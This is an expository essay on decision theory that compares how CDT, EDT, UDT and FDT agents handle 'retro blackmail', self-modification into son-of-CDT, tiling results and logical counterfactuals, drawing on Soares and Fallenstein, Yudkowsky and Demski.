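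1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to modify themselves.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma once.

Any edit the agent makes to itself at step 1 will also be in the copy. If it leaves itself alone, two CDT agents will meet at step 4, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it makes itself cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and the agent will get 2. Its own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1, but the copy's cooperation raises it by 2, so it makes the edit.

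Now suppose the agent did nothing at step 1 and considers the same edit at step 3. The copy already exists, and the edit won't reach it. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates:

- Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

The edit lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever p is, so the agent declines it. The copy makes the same calculation and declines too, and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning leaves out the logical fact that if one of them modifies itself, so will the other.

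They accept that CDT gives the right advice to an outsider. A programmer who can change the agent's code after it has been copied should make the agent defect, because nobody is making the same change to the copy. At step 3, the CDT agent evaluates its own edit as if that programmer were making it.

Suppose that at step 1 the agent only adds the instruction "cooperate at step 4" and keeps using CDT for later edits. At step 3 it would calculate that deleting the instruction gains it 1, and its copy would do the same. To secure the payoff of 2, the agent also has to change how it will decide about future edits, which means giving up CDT at least for this game.

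### A target that moves

The agent wants the same thing at step 3 as it did at step 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences determine which act is best only when combined with a method for working out what would happen under each act. They call this combination the agent's "optimization target".

A CDT agent evaluates an act by imagining a different act in its place and tracing the effects forward from that moment. At step 1 those effects include the copy's later behaviour, but at step 3 they don't, so the agent's target changes even though its preferences stay the same. The agent can foresee this change at step 1 and, by its current target, the change is bad. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change at step 1, but no longer has one at step 3.

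Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an example of a CDT agent that pays to constrain itself and then pays to remove the constraint. Before a predictor arrives to set up Newcomb's problem, the agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the predictor has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if it unexpectedly got the chance. It would do so even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

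Economists call this behaviour dynamically inconsistent and usually treat it as a sign of irrationality. A defender of CDT can resist the label. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected his preferences to change when he heard the Sirens, but the CDT agent always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and binds itself to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, considers this reply and proposes a test based only on outcomes. If agents who decide on an act early fare no better than agents who decide on the same act late, then paying to decide early is a symptom of inconsistency. CDT fails the test in the four-step story, because a pair of identical agents that resolved to cooperate at step 3 would get 2 each, the same as a pair whose common ancestor had resolved to cooperate at step 1. The causal theorist will answer that only the early resolution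 causes the copy to cooperate. Yudkowsky admits that his test thinly disguises the old disagreement over Newcomb's problem.

An EDT agent also has reason to change itself. In a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, researchers give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the subject $1 million, and the other creates a desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Among those who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. After drinking, an EDT agent chooses chocolate, which it values at $900,000, over vanilla, which it values at $101,000. Before it drinks, the agent gets no evidence about the soda from committing to a flavour, so it values vanilla at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000 and would rather commit to vanilla.

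### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, so one can ask which decision theory a given theory recommends. A theory is "self-recommending" if it always recommends itself, a term Soares and Fallenstein take from Skyrms and Christopher Meacham. CDT is not self-recommending, since an agent about to face a Newcomblike problem would rather not be using it. Yudkowsky calls an algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" when an agent using it wishes it had a different one.

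A theory can pass this test and still be useless. Arbital gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, whose followers always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent following it would choose Alphabetical over Causal and Logical Decision Theory, and so would not change itself.

A sensible theory can also fail the test of reflective consistency if the circumstances are odd enough. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers a parent two boxes, containing $1,000 and $2,000, and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses between them by alphabetical order. It reads thoughts, so the parent can't just pretend to choose that way. An expected utility maximiser that could rewrite itself would become an agent that chooses alphabetically, but Yudkowsky doesn't count this against expected utility. He counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only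 if the problem treats all agents who make the same decision alike, however they reach it.

An agent might also remain a CDT agent because it values reasoning causally more than any sum of money. Yudkowsky considers this agent only trivially consistent. The agents that matter for retro blackmail care about money, not about how they reason.

### Son-of-CDT

CDT agents that want to stop using CDT don't adopt a decision theory that handles every Newcomblike problem well. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent modifying itself at time t will choose to act from then on in whatever way would have been best according to the causal graph as it stood at time t. The modified agent does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t but badly in those that began before.

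This successor is nicknamed "son-of-CDT". Arbital contrasts it with "logical decision theories", a family that includes UDT and FDT. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever that output appears. If a CDT agent first gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am, son-of-CDT follows logical decision theory for correlations that form after 7am and CDT for correlations that formed earlier.

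Suppose the agent modifies itself at 7am, and a perfect predictor named Omega sets out the two boxes at 9am. If Omega scanned the agent at 8am, the modified agent takes one box and finds $1 million in it, but if the scan was at 6am, it takes both and gets $1,000. Omega is equally well informed both times, because from the 6am scan it can work out that the agent will modify itself at 7am and what it will do afterwards. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma, the modified agent cooperates with a clone made at 8am and defects against one made at 6am, even though the 6am clone modifies itself in the same way at 7am and the two are identical when they play.

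The agent doesn't need to know which problems lie ahead, because a general rule about when correlations formed covers all of them. But if it delays the change until 8am, a scan taken at 7:30 will predate the change, and the agent will lose the million.

Once the agent has made the change, it has no reason to change itself again, because it now judges every option by the 7am causal graph. By that graph, a later cut-off would lose the benefits of one-boxing for anyone who scans the agent between 7am and the new cut-off, and an earlier one would make it forgo $1,000 when facing an Omega whose prediction it can't affect. A CDT agent therefore makes one large change and stops, rather than approaching a logical decision theory by successive improvements. A retro blackmailer works from the original source code, which predates any change the agent could make, so son-of-CDT pays her just as the original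 CDT agent would.

A causal agent writes in the exception for old scans because, with Omega's earlier prediction held fixed, the exception looks like a gain of $1,000. People often object that the exception is pointless. Omega saw the code before the change but knew the change was coming, so an agent that simply became a one-boxer would find the million even in these cases. The agent can know that Omega foresaw its edit, but it would treat that as a reason to leave out the exception only if it already used a logical decision theory.

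The objection is stronger if the agent can't write exceptions. Suppose it can only remain a CDT agent or become a one-boxer in every Newcomb's problem. Let s be the probability that the Omega it meets will have read the new code, and let Omega be right 99% of the time. Becoming a one-boxer is then worth 979,000s − 1,000(1 − s) dollars, which is positive if s is above about 0.1%. Almost any CDT agent that expected to meet predictors would make this change. An Omega that had scanned the agent earlier would foresee the change and very probably fill the box. An agent that couldn't write exceptions into its successor would therefore end up richer than one that could.

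### Clock time or causal dependence

Whether son-of-CDT takes one box or two in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent's self-modification at 7am can causally affect the prediction, not on when the prediction is made. Suppose one predictor receives a snapshot of the agent taken at 6:59, just before it modifies itself, and sets up Newcomb's problem at noon. A second predictor has no snapshot but watches the agent all morning and bases her forecast on what she observes. Both make their forecasts after 7am, and both can forecast the agent's behaviour perfectly, but son-of-CDT takes both boxes from the predictor with the snapshot and one box from the predictor who watched it.

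As with the archived code, the test is whether the forecast depends causally on the modification. The edit influences what the observer sees but not the snapshot. It also can't influence the forecast of a predictor so far away that no signal from the agent could reach her before she fills the box. She may act hours after the edit, but son-of-CDT still ignores its correlation with her. An edit can't affect earlier events, but it may leave many later ones unaffected too, so timing alone doesn't always show whether a forecast depends on it.

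Causal dependence can also be partial, as when a predictor consults the current code with probability w and otherwise relies on the old snapshot. If she is 99% accurate either way, the calculation is the same as for the edit without exceptions, so a w just above 0.1% is enough for son-of-CDT to one-box. Against the blackmailer, the threshold is again one third.

Someone who wants to exploit son-of-CDT therefore has a reason to use out-of-date information. A blackmailer who has the agent's old and new code benefits from ignoring the new code and convincing the agent that she has done so, because the agent will refuse her if the new code influences her decision too much.

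### Other candidates for the successor

The argument for son-of-CDT is informal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for computing the expected utility of whole decision algorithms. He showed that a CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem would prefer a version of itself with a one-boxing rule to its present self, but left open whether it would prefer some third algorithm to both.

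Some people think that the third algorithm would be a logical decision theory without exceptions. Imagine a CDT agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and can hand over control to a successor of any design. A fully logical successor would earn more than son-of-CDT in Newcomblike problems that began before the handover, and could use the money to make more paperclips. They argue that since CDT agents choose whatever causes the best results, this one should build the logical successor.

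This argument mixes up two comparisons. Agents who build logical successors do end up with more paperclips than agents who build son-of-CDT. But the CDT agent compares its options with the old prediction held fixed, and then the logical successor is $1,000 poorer in every such problem. The argument would work if building a successor led Omega to examine it and revise the prediction. But the prediction would then depend causally on the handover, so son-of-CDT would also take one box and the two successors would do equally well. It makes no difference that the agent is building a new machine instead of editing itself, since CDT evaluates both acts the same way.

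Others argue that a CDT agent would build whatever its environment rewards. If it expected somebody to pay large sums to alphabetisers, it would build an alphabetiser. They are right, so the usual description of son-of-CDT assumes that other agents respond only to what the successor does or would do, not to how it decides.

The competing answers therefore belong to different assumptions:

| Assumption | What the CDT agent builds |
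|---|---|
| It can write any rule, and others respond only to behaviour | Son-of-CDT |
| Others respond only to behaviour, and every predictor examines the successor | Son-of-CDT or a fully logical agent, which act alike |
| It can't write exceptions for old predictions, and expects enough predictors to read the new code | A fully logical agent |
| Others reward a particular way of deciding | An agent that decides in that way, if the reward is large enough |

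Soares and Fallenstein's version of retro blackmail fits the first assumption. The agent can modify itself however it likes, and the researcher only wants to know whether the agent will pay.

### Leaving the repair to the agent

Soares and Fallenstein discuss son-of-CDT in response to the objection that a very capable AI system with a flawed decision theory will have an incentive to improve how it makes decisions, so perhaps its programmers needn't solve the problem themselves. They reply that an agent has an incentive to get better at achieving its current optimization target, but by default has no incentive to replace that target with a better one. A CDT agent would fix how it handles future predictors because the fix has causal benefits. It would reject the patch against retro blackmail because it counts only causal benefits, which is also why it needs the patch. Greater intelligence would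 only help it see more clearly that the patch has no causal benefit.

The argument applies to flaws in the standard an agent uses to judge corrections, so it doesn't show that agents can never correct mistakes in their own reasoning. An agent whose only flaw was bad arithmetic could still recognise a better calculator.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a less direct form of delegation. The system could try to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted given more time to think, rather than improve its decision theory by its own standards. This avoids using CDT to evaluate itself, but the programmers would still have to trust the system to work out well what humans would have wanted. They would also have to fill the gaps in CDT's causal graph and settle which policies the system counts as available. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an indirect approach would change the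 focus of decision theory research but not make it unnecessary.

A separate obstacle arises even when everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models a program that must decide whether to accept proposed changes to itself. If there are no limits on the proposals, no procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other change. The proof uses proposed changes whose behaviour depends on the decision to accept or reject them. The program can check every proposal if there is a known, finite number of them and a bounded test for each. The CDT agent in retro blackmail would gain nothing from such a test, because it already evaluates the patch correctly by its own standard.

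### Which properties survive self-modification

A property of an agent "tiles" if agents that have it aren't motivated to remove it, so that it repeats from one version to the next. Early work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. As LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains, such an agent would trust its successors if it could prove that whatever they conclude is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true. An agent therefore can't fully endorse a successor that reasons from the same axioms. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a toy program that accepts successors it can prove safe but fails to prove itself safe. A small adjustment lets the program trust itself again.

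In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem doesn't create the same obstacle. They note that CDT fails to tile in Newcomb's problem and look for conditions under which UDT does tile. A UDT agent evaluates policies before taking its observations into account, and picks the one that would be best if its algorithm selected it.

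Their first theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes a self-modification, they construct another that looks the same from outside but leaves the code alone. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron instead pretends to do so, and afterwards acts as the rewired robot would have. The two policies look the same from outside, so they are equally good, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

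In retro blackmail, then, a UDT agent whose policy is already to refuse the demand neither gains nor loses from the patch, so it wouldn't pay $49 million to avoid it. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, and an indifferent agent might still make the edit. The assumption about outward behaviour excludes cases like the superintelligence that rewards alphabetisers, where any agent might have reason to change.

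Demski and colleagues find this first result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. In practice, an agent can't work out in advance what it will do in every situation. They therefore study an older version of UDT that chooses one response at a time. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. The agent is told which round it is in, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red in the other round, it presses red in this one.

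An agent with this problem has a reason to modify itself. To prove a tiling theorem for the older version, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such problems arise, but they concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. Their third theorem uses weaker coordination assumptions and an agent that knows which rule its later self will follow but not what that self will do. The theorem covers only edits that force a single response to a single observation. The agent reasons that its later self will choose the best response anyway, so forcing one gains it nothing.

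They call these results "mathematical sketches" and point out that the third still makes a demanding assumption, that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you've found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. For an agent that learns from experience, and under further conditions on how its choices in different situations relate to each other, the average error shrinks to zero over time. Large errors can still happen occasionally, however, and a single permanent edit made on one of those occasions could end the tiling. Demski and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent can't learn from experience whether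 a permanent change was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

Tiling preserves an agent's faults as well as its strengths. A UDT agent evaluates policies with its starting probabilities, and Demski and colleagues warn that these may be terrible if the agent has limited computing power, since it hasn't yet had time to think. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says of UDT that "in some senses, [it] does not learn", and describes attempts to let an updateless agent revise some of its starting probabilities without updating on everything it sees. A UDT agent would judge any proposed correction to its starting probabilities by those same probabilities, so its programmers would face a version of the problem that Soares and Fallenstein raise about CDT.

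The theorems also concern agents very different from the AI systems people build. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classifies formal results on goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. It leaves open whether safeguards persist when a system based on a language model repeatedly revises its own method of improvement.

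## How rival decision theories come to refuse

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would refuse the retro blackmailer even without the patch. It differs from a CDT agent in two ways. First, it chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation it might make, whereas a CDT agent waits to see what happens and then picks an act. Second, when it considers giving a different answer, it supposes that its program gives that answer wherever anyone runs or predicts the program. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes functional decision theory (FDT) as CDT with exactly these two changes. An agent with only one of them resists some blackmailers and pays others.

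### Choosing a policy

In counterfactual blackmail, CDT recommends paying but also recommends building agents that refuse. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the two recommendations differ because the designer compares policies, whereas the agent compares acts once it has seen the virus.

An agent can reason like its designer. It lists its policies, works out the expected utility of each without assuming anything about what it will see, and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that policy tells it to do about the observation it has actually made. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that works like this. The variant still counts only causal effects, but it traces them from a standpoint before the researcher reads the code, as if the agent were choosing what to precommit to. In millions of dollars, the two policies come to:

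- Pay if the virus comes: −100
- Refuse if the virus comes: 0

The agent adopts a policy of refusing and would follow it even if a message arrived with proof that the virus was out, though a perfect predictor never sends that message to such an agent.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that it may seem strange for an agent to set aside its own observation when it chooses. They write that the agent, in a sense, acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of the blackmailer's prediction of how it would respond. They also argue that choosing among policies can only help, because "do whatever is best given what you see" is itself a policy. An agent that compares all policies can always choose that one, while an agent that starts from its observations has no way to adopt the others. This argument judges policies by their average results, as assessed before the agent has seen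 anything. Critics who call it irrational to refuse once the threat has arrived reject that standard.

MacDermott and colleagues express the difference with an extra node in the causal graph. Besides the node for the agent's act, they draw one for the rule that produces the act, and the predictor's forecast depends on the rule. A CDT agent sets the act and takes its observations as given:

EU(act) = E[U | do(act), observations]

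An agent that chooses policies sets the rule and leaves the observations open:

EU(rule) = E[U | do(rule)]

E[U | …] is expected utility given the conditions after the bar. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a CDT agent takes both, but an agent that chooses a rule for how to act takes only one, because a different rule would have led to a different prediction, and the agent would then have seen different contents in the boxes.

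### Why a policy isn't enough against retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein say that the policy-choosing variant of CDT still pays in retro blackmail. They don't spell out the calculation, but it is short. Let v be the probability that the virus comes. Adopting a policy has no causal effect on the original source code, so v is the same for both policies:

- Pay if the virus comes: −100v
- Refuse if the virus comes: −150v

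Paying is better for any v above zero. Judging its options from an earlier standpoint helped the agent in counterfactual blackmail because its policy could still influence the researcher at that point, but in retro blackmail there was never such a time. The variant also declines the patch, for the same reason as an ordinary CDT agent, and it fares the same as son-of-CDT against both kinds of blackmailer.

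MacDermott and colleagues point out that in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code, a change in your own policy can mean two things. It can mean a change in what your own copy of the code physically compiles to, which leaves your twin's policy as it was, or a change in how that code compiles everywhere, which changes your twin's policy too. A causal theorist understands it in the first way, so a CDT agent defects even if it chooses policies. The same reasoning applies to retro blackmail, where the predicted instance of the agent plays the role of the twin.

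### Logical dependence

UDT began with a blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which treats an agent's choice as the output of a program. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that has received an input X and must return an output. Every program that calls S with that input will receive the same output. The choice also determines what happens in programs that call some other algorithm S′, if S′ always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical world as one large program that calls S in various places. The agent finds those places and returns the output that leads to the best outcome for the whole program.

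One of his examples is a bet that the agent learns about only after losing it. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is never wrong. If S returns "give" for heads, the agent ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S returns "keep", the agent ends up with $100 either way. So the agent gives up the $100 even though it knows that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing in return.

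Retro blackmail is also easy to write as a program of this kind. The program runs the agent's original code with the researcher's demand as input. If the result is "pay", it releases the virus and runs the real agent on the same input. An agent reasoning in Dai's way treats these runs as two calls to the same algorithm. If the algorithm returns "pay", both calls return it and the agent loses $100 million. If it returns "refuse", the program does not release the virus. The agent therefore returns "refuse".

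Suppose an agent recognised this dependence but treated the virus as settled once it had seen it. If offered the patch beforehand, it would accept, because it would expect the predicted instance to accept as well. Without the patch, it would pay when the demand came, because the virus would already be out and it would be comparing −100 with −150. Recognising logical dependence is therefore enough to make an agent accept the patch beforehand, but to refuse the demand without the patch, it must also choose by policy.

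The dependence holds only if the original code already reasons in this way. Suppose programmers build a CDT agent and replace its decision theory with UDT a year later, and nothing in the original code suggests that they would. A retro blackmailer studies the original program, finds that it pays, and releases the virus. The original program's behavior does not depend on what the UDT agent decides, so the upgrade does not protect the agent from a blackmailer who has the old code. The agent faces the virus whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, and it does better to pay.

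### Finding the refusal by proof

Soares and Fallenstein give a precise form of UDT that compares policies by searching for proofs. The program A() computes the agent's policy, and the program E() computes the agent's outcome in an environment that contains it. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which many facts about programs can also be stated and proved.

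They run the algorithm on retro blackmail without the patch, to show that UDT doesn't depend on it. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The search goes like this:

1. Take the best outcome, 0, and the policy Pay. Look for a proof that if A() = Pay, then E() = 0. If the agent's program pays, then the instance that the researcher examines pays too, so she deploys the virus and the agent loses 100. There is no such proof.
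2. Keep the outcome 0 and take the policy Refuse. Look for a proof that if A() = Refuse, then E() = 0. If the program refuses, the researcher's instance refuses, and she leaves the agent alone. This proof exists, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

The algorithm stops before it reaches −100 or −150. It also doesn't need the locations of the agent's copies in the environment as input, because any proof about E() must account for every place where A() matters.

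This algorithm defines the best policy, but nobody could run it. Before moving on from Pay in the first step, it must establish that no proof exists, and there are infinitely many candidates to check. That would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable because they want to know what a good decision is before they ask how to compute one.

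A more serious difficulty comes from classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that the agent doesn't pay. It could then prove "if A() = Pay, then E() = 0", and every other statement that begins with "if A() = Pay". The search would end at the first step and return Pay because of a proof that has nothing to do with blackmail.

When the algorithm evaluates itself, this can't happen. If arithmetic proved that the algorithm doesn't return Pay, the algorithm would find the empty proof and return Pay, so arithmetic would have proved something false. The proofs the algorithm finds about its own policies are therefore genuine. Soares and Fallenstein take this argument from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

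The protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates a different program, such as one that refuses whatever its input. It is easy to prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't pay, so the algorithm finds a proof that paying would lead to the outcome 0, and names Pay as the program's best policy. In fact a program that paid would lose $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example in their conference paper, with three actions called High, Med and Low that are worth 3, 2 and 1. When the algorithm evaluates a program that always outputs Low, it will recommend Med if it happens to check Med before High. They find this troubling because a definition of the best available action ought to give the right answer for any agent. They also wonder which programs count as agents, and in the longer paper they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one.

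The algorithm also needs a proof that a policy leads to a definite outcome, which it won't find if the outcome depends on chance. If the researcher makes random mistakes, for example, paying leads to 0 or −100 and refusing leads to 0 or −150, so neither policy provably leads to a single outcome. When the search fails, the algorithm returns Pay, the first policy in alphabetical order. The algorithm may also be unable to find a proof if the researcher is herself searching for proofs about what a UDT agent will do.

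### FDT and mechanical blackmail

FDT uses a graph instead of proofs, which lets it handle chance. An FDT agent chooses the act a that maximises:

E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)]

Here x is what the agent has observed, and FDT(x) is a node for the output of its decision function on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the formula for CDT, in which the agent uses its observations to revise its beliefs and then sets its physical act. An FDT agent uses its observations to determine which node to set. If it is holding a blackmail letter, it sets its function's output for the input "letter", and everything that depends on that output changes too, including the blackmailer's prediction.

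They apply this to mechanical blackmail, which has the same structure as counterfactual blackmail. Instead of the virus, the blackmailer has a program that would publish information incriminating both her and the agent, which would cost each of them $1 million. She demands $1,000 to stop it.

CDT and EDT agents pay once the letter arrives. Fiona, the FDT agent in the example, compares two possible outputs of her decision algorithm for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly sends the letter and Fiona loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a letter would cost her $1 million, but she almost certainly never gets one, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would not want to switch to CDT in this case, because she reasons that an algorithm that made such exceptions would attract blackmailers.

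They don't run this calculation on retro blackmail, but the graph is easy to adapt. The researcher's instance and the real agent compute the same function on the same demand, so one node feeds both. Setting it to "refuse" removes the virus, just as it does for a UDT agent. Like that agent, Fiona neither gains nor loses from the patch.

### When the blackmailer can be wrong

Suppose the researcher threatens an agent that would pay with probability a, and an agent that would refuse with probability b. In millions, a policy of paying has an expected value of −100a, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of −150b. Refusing is better when:

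150b < 100a

UDT and FDT agents refuse if b is less than two thirds of a. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, payers lose $90 million on average and refusers lose $15 million, so these agents refuse. If b is 0.7 instead, payers still lose $90 million but refusers lose $105 million, so they pay. With a at 0.9, they switch from refusing to paying at b = 0.6.

A defender of CDT can accept this inequality, because the theories disagree about what values to put into it. For a CDT agent facing retro blackmail, the agent's policy has no effect on whether the researcher makes the threat, so a and b are equal and refusing can never be better. For UDT and FDT agents, a and b are the chances of a threat given each output of the program, and they differ as long as the researcher's forecast tracks that output.

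In mechanical blackmail the damage is a thousand times the demand, so even a very small error rate can change whether Fiona should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, slightly less than the $1,000 Fiona would lose by paying, so she refuses, even when she knows that the blackmailer sent her letter by mistake. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

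A fallible blackmailer can therefore still get money out of these agents by demanding less. With damage L and a demand of D, refusing is better only when bL is less than aD. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, with damage of $150 million, a UDT agent refuses demands above about $16.7 million and pays smaller ones. Smaller demands are less attractive to the researcher, though, because she still risks $150 million to make them. Even if she cared only about expected money, she would have to be more than 90% sure of payment before demanding $16 million.

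Against a reckless blackmailer, a and b are both 1, so UDT and FDT agents pay. Soares and Fallenstein find an uncomfortable result in a related game from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this, reasons that the agent will adapt to whatever she writes, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets less than the human even though it is the better predictor. A blackmailer who could make her threats equally independent of the agent's response would have the same advantage as the human.

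### Evidential decision theory, with and without the patch

EDT's verdicts on retro blackmail depend on whether the agent can act before it learns about the virus. EDT agents count correlations whether or not they come from causes, which is some reason to expect them to resist the blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT suffers from "similar instability under self-modification", but its verdicts can be derived from its formula.

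Suppose an EDT agent can apply the patch before the researcher decides. It doesn't yet know what the predicted instance does, and its own choice is evidence about that. If it patches, it should expect that the instance patches too and that there will be no virus. If it doesn't, it should expect that the instance leaves the patch off and the researcher collects $100 million. So the EDT agent patches itself and would pay up to $100 million to do so, whereas the CDT agent would pay $49 million to keep the same patch off.

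An EDT agent without the patch pays once the virus is out, as it does in counterfactual blackmail, because its choice gives it no further evidence about the researcher. It would also decline a patch offered only at this stage. A CDT agent wants the patch only if it will be in the code the researcher reads, whereas an EDT agent wants it only while the agent doesn't yet know what she has done.

An EDT agent could gain by arranging beforehand never to find out whether the virus had been released. Refusing to send money would then remain evidence that there was no virus, so the agent would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold.

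Whether an EDT agent patches depends on what it knows about itself. If it is already certain that it won't patch, the probability of anything given that it patches is undefined, and EDT gives it no reason to patch. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Wolfgang Spohn, who observed that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about its own choice can end up doing anything. Near-certainty can be just as harmful. They imagine an agent that must choose between $1 and $100 and believes it will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has disturbed its brain, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent with this belief takes the $1.

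The same could happen with the patch. If the agent thinks it would patch itself only because of a cosmic ray, then patching gives it no evidence about the researcher's instance, which no cosmic ray has struck. Let e be the probability that the instance patches given that the agent does, and suppose the instance certainly doesn't patch if the agent doesn't. The expected value is −150(1 − e) for patching and −100 for not patching, so the agent patches only if e is above one third.

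Some defenders of EDT assume that the agent has more self-knowledge. Ellery Eells argued that an agent can usually sense its own inclinations before it acts. Once it knows that it is inclined to take one box, taking one box gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Under this "tickle defence", an EDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By the same reasoning, an agent that could sense whether it was the patching type would gain no evidence by patching, so it would decline to patch. An EDT agent that protects itself must therefore still be uncertain what it will choose at the time it chooses, and must believe that whatever determines its choice also determines what the researcher's instance does.

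An EDT agent could also choose among policies by how good the news of having each one would be. It would then refuse both kinds of blackmailer, since a policy of refusing is evidence that no virus will come. It would also refuse to pay in evidential blackmail, where the message is good news to those who pay. Soares and Fallenstein put the chance of a scandal in that case at 0.4%. Before any message arrives, the expected cost is $100.2 million for a policy of paying and $0.6 million for a policy of refusing, provided that the policy is not evidence about the scandal.

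With a perfect predictor, and with original code that already follows the theory in question, the verdicts are:

| Theory | Counterfactual blackmail, virus out | Retro blackmail, patch offered before the virus | Retro blackmail, no patch, virus out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Declines the patch and pays | Pays |
| CDT, choosing policies | Refuses | Declines the patch and pays | Pays |
| EDT, uncertain of its own choice | Pays | Patches | Pays |
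| Logical dependence, taking the virus as settled | Pays | Patches | Pays |
| EDT, choosing policies | Refuses | Refuses with or without the patch | Refuses |
| UDT and FDT | Refuses | Refuses with or without the patch | Refuses |

Where the entry is "patches" or "refuses", the researcher foresees that choice and the agent loses nothing. The entries for refusing after the virus has been released describe what the agent would do in a situation its policy prevents.

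### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

UDT and FDT agents refuse because they accept a statement such as "if my program returned 'pay', the researcher would have predicted payment". But given its code and input, the program couldn't return "pay", so the statement has an impossible antecedent. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible, and Soares and Fallenstein call the ones that decision theory needs "logical counterfactuals".

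Some claims about what would happen if a false mathematical statement were true seem plainly right. In the conference paper, Soares and Fallenstein consider what would happen if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Much of the cryptography on the Internet would fail. The claim that it would fail if P equalled NP would still seem right if mathematicians proved that P doesn't equal NP. Yet in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, including that the cryptography would be safe.

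A graph avoids this problem only if its arrows are already correct. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if another machine ran it in a different programming language or in disguised form. They also ask how to treat programs that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, such as the decision procedure of someone who has an imperfect model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that FDT receives a correct graph as one of its inputs. They call working out such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

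CDT also needs a graph, and Arbital notes that philosophers have often treated causal counterfactuals as if they were self-evident. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They regard this gap as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people often manage to consider how their choices bear on someone else's predictions. Soares and Fallenstein are less confident, saying it isn't clear that a satisfactory method exists or even that the questions are meaningful.

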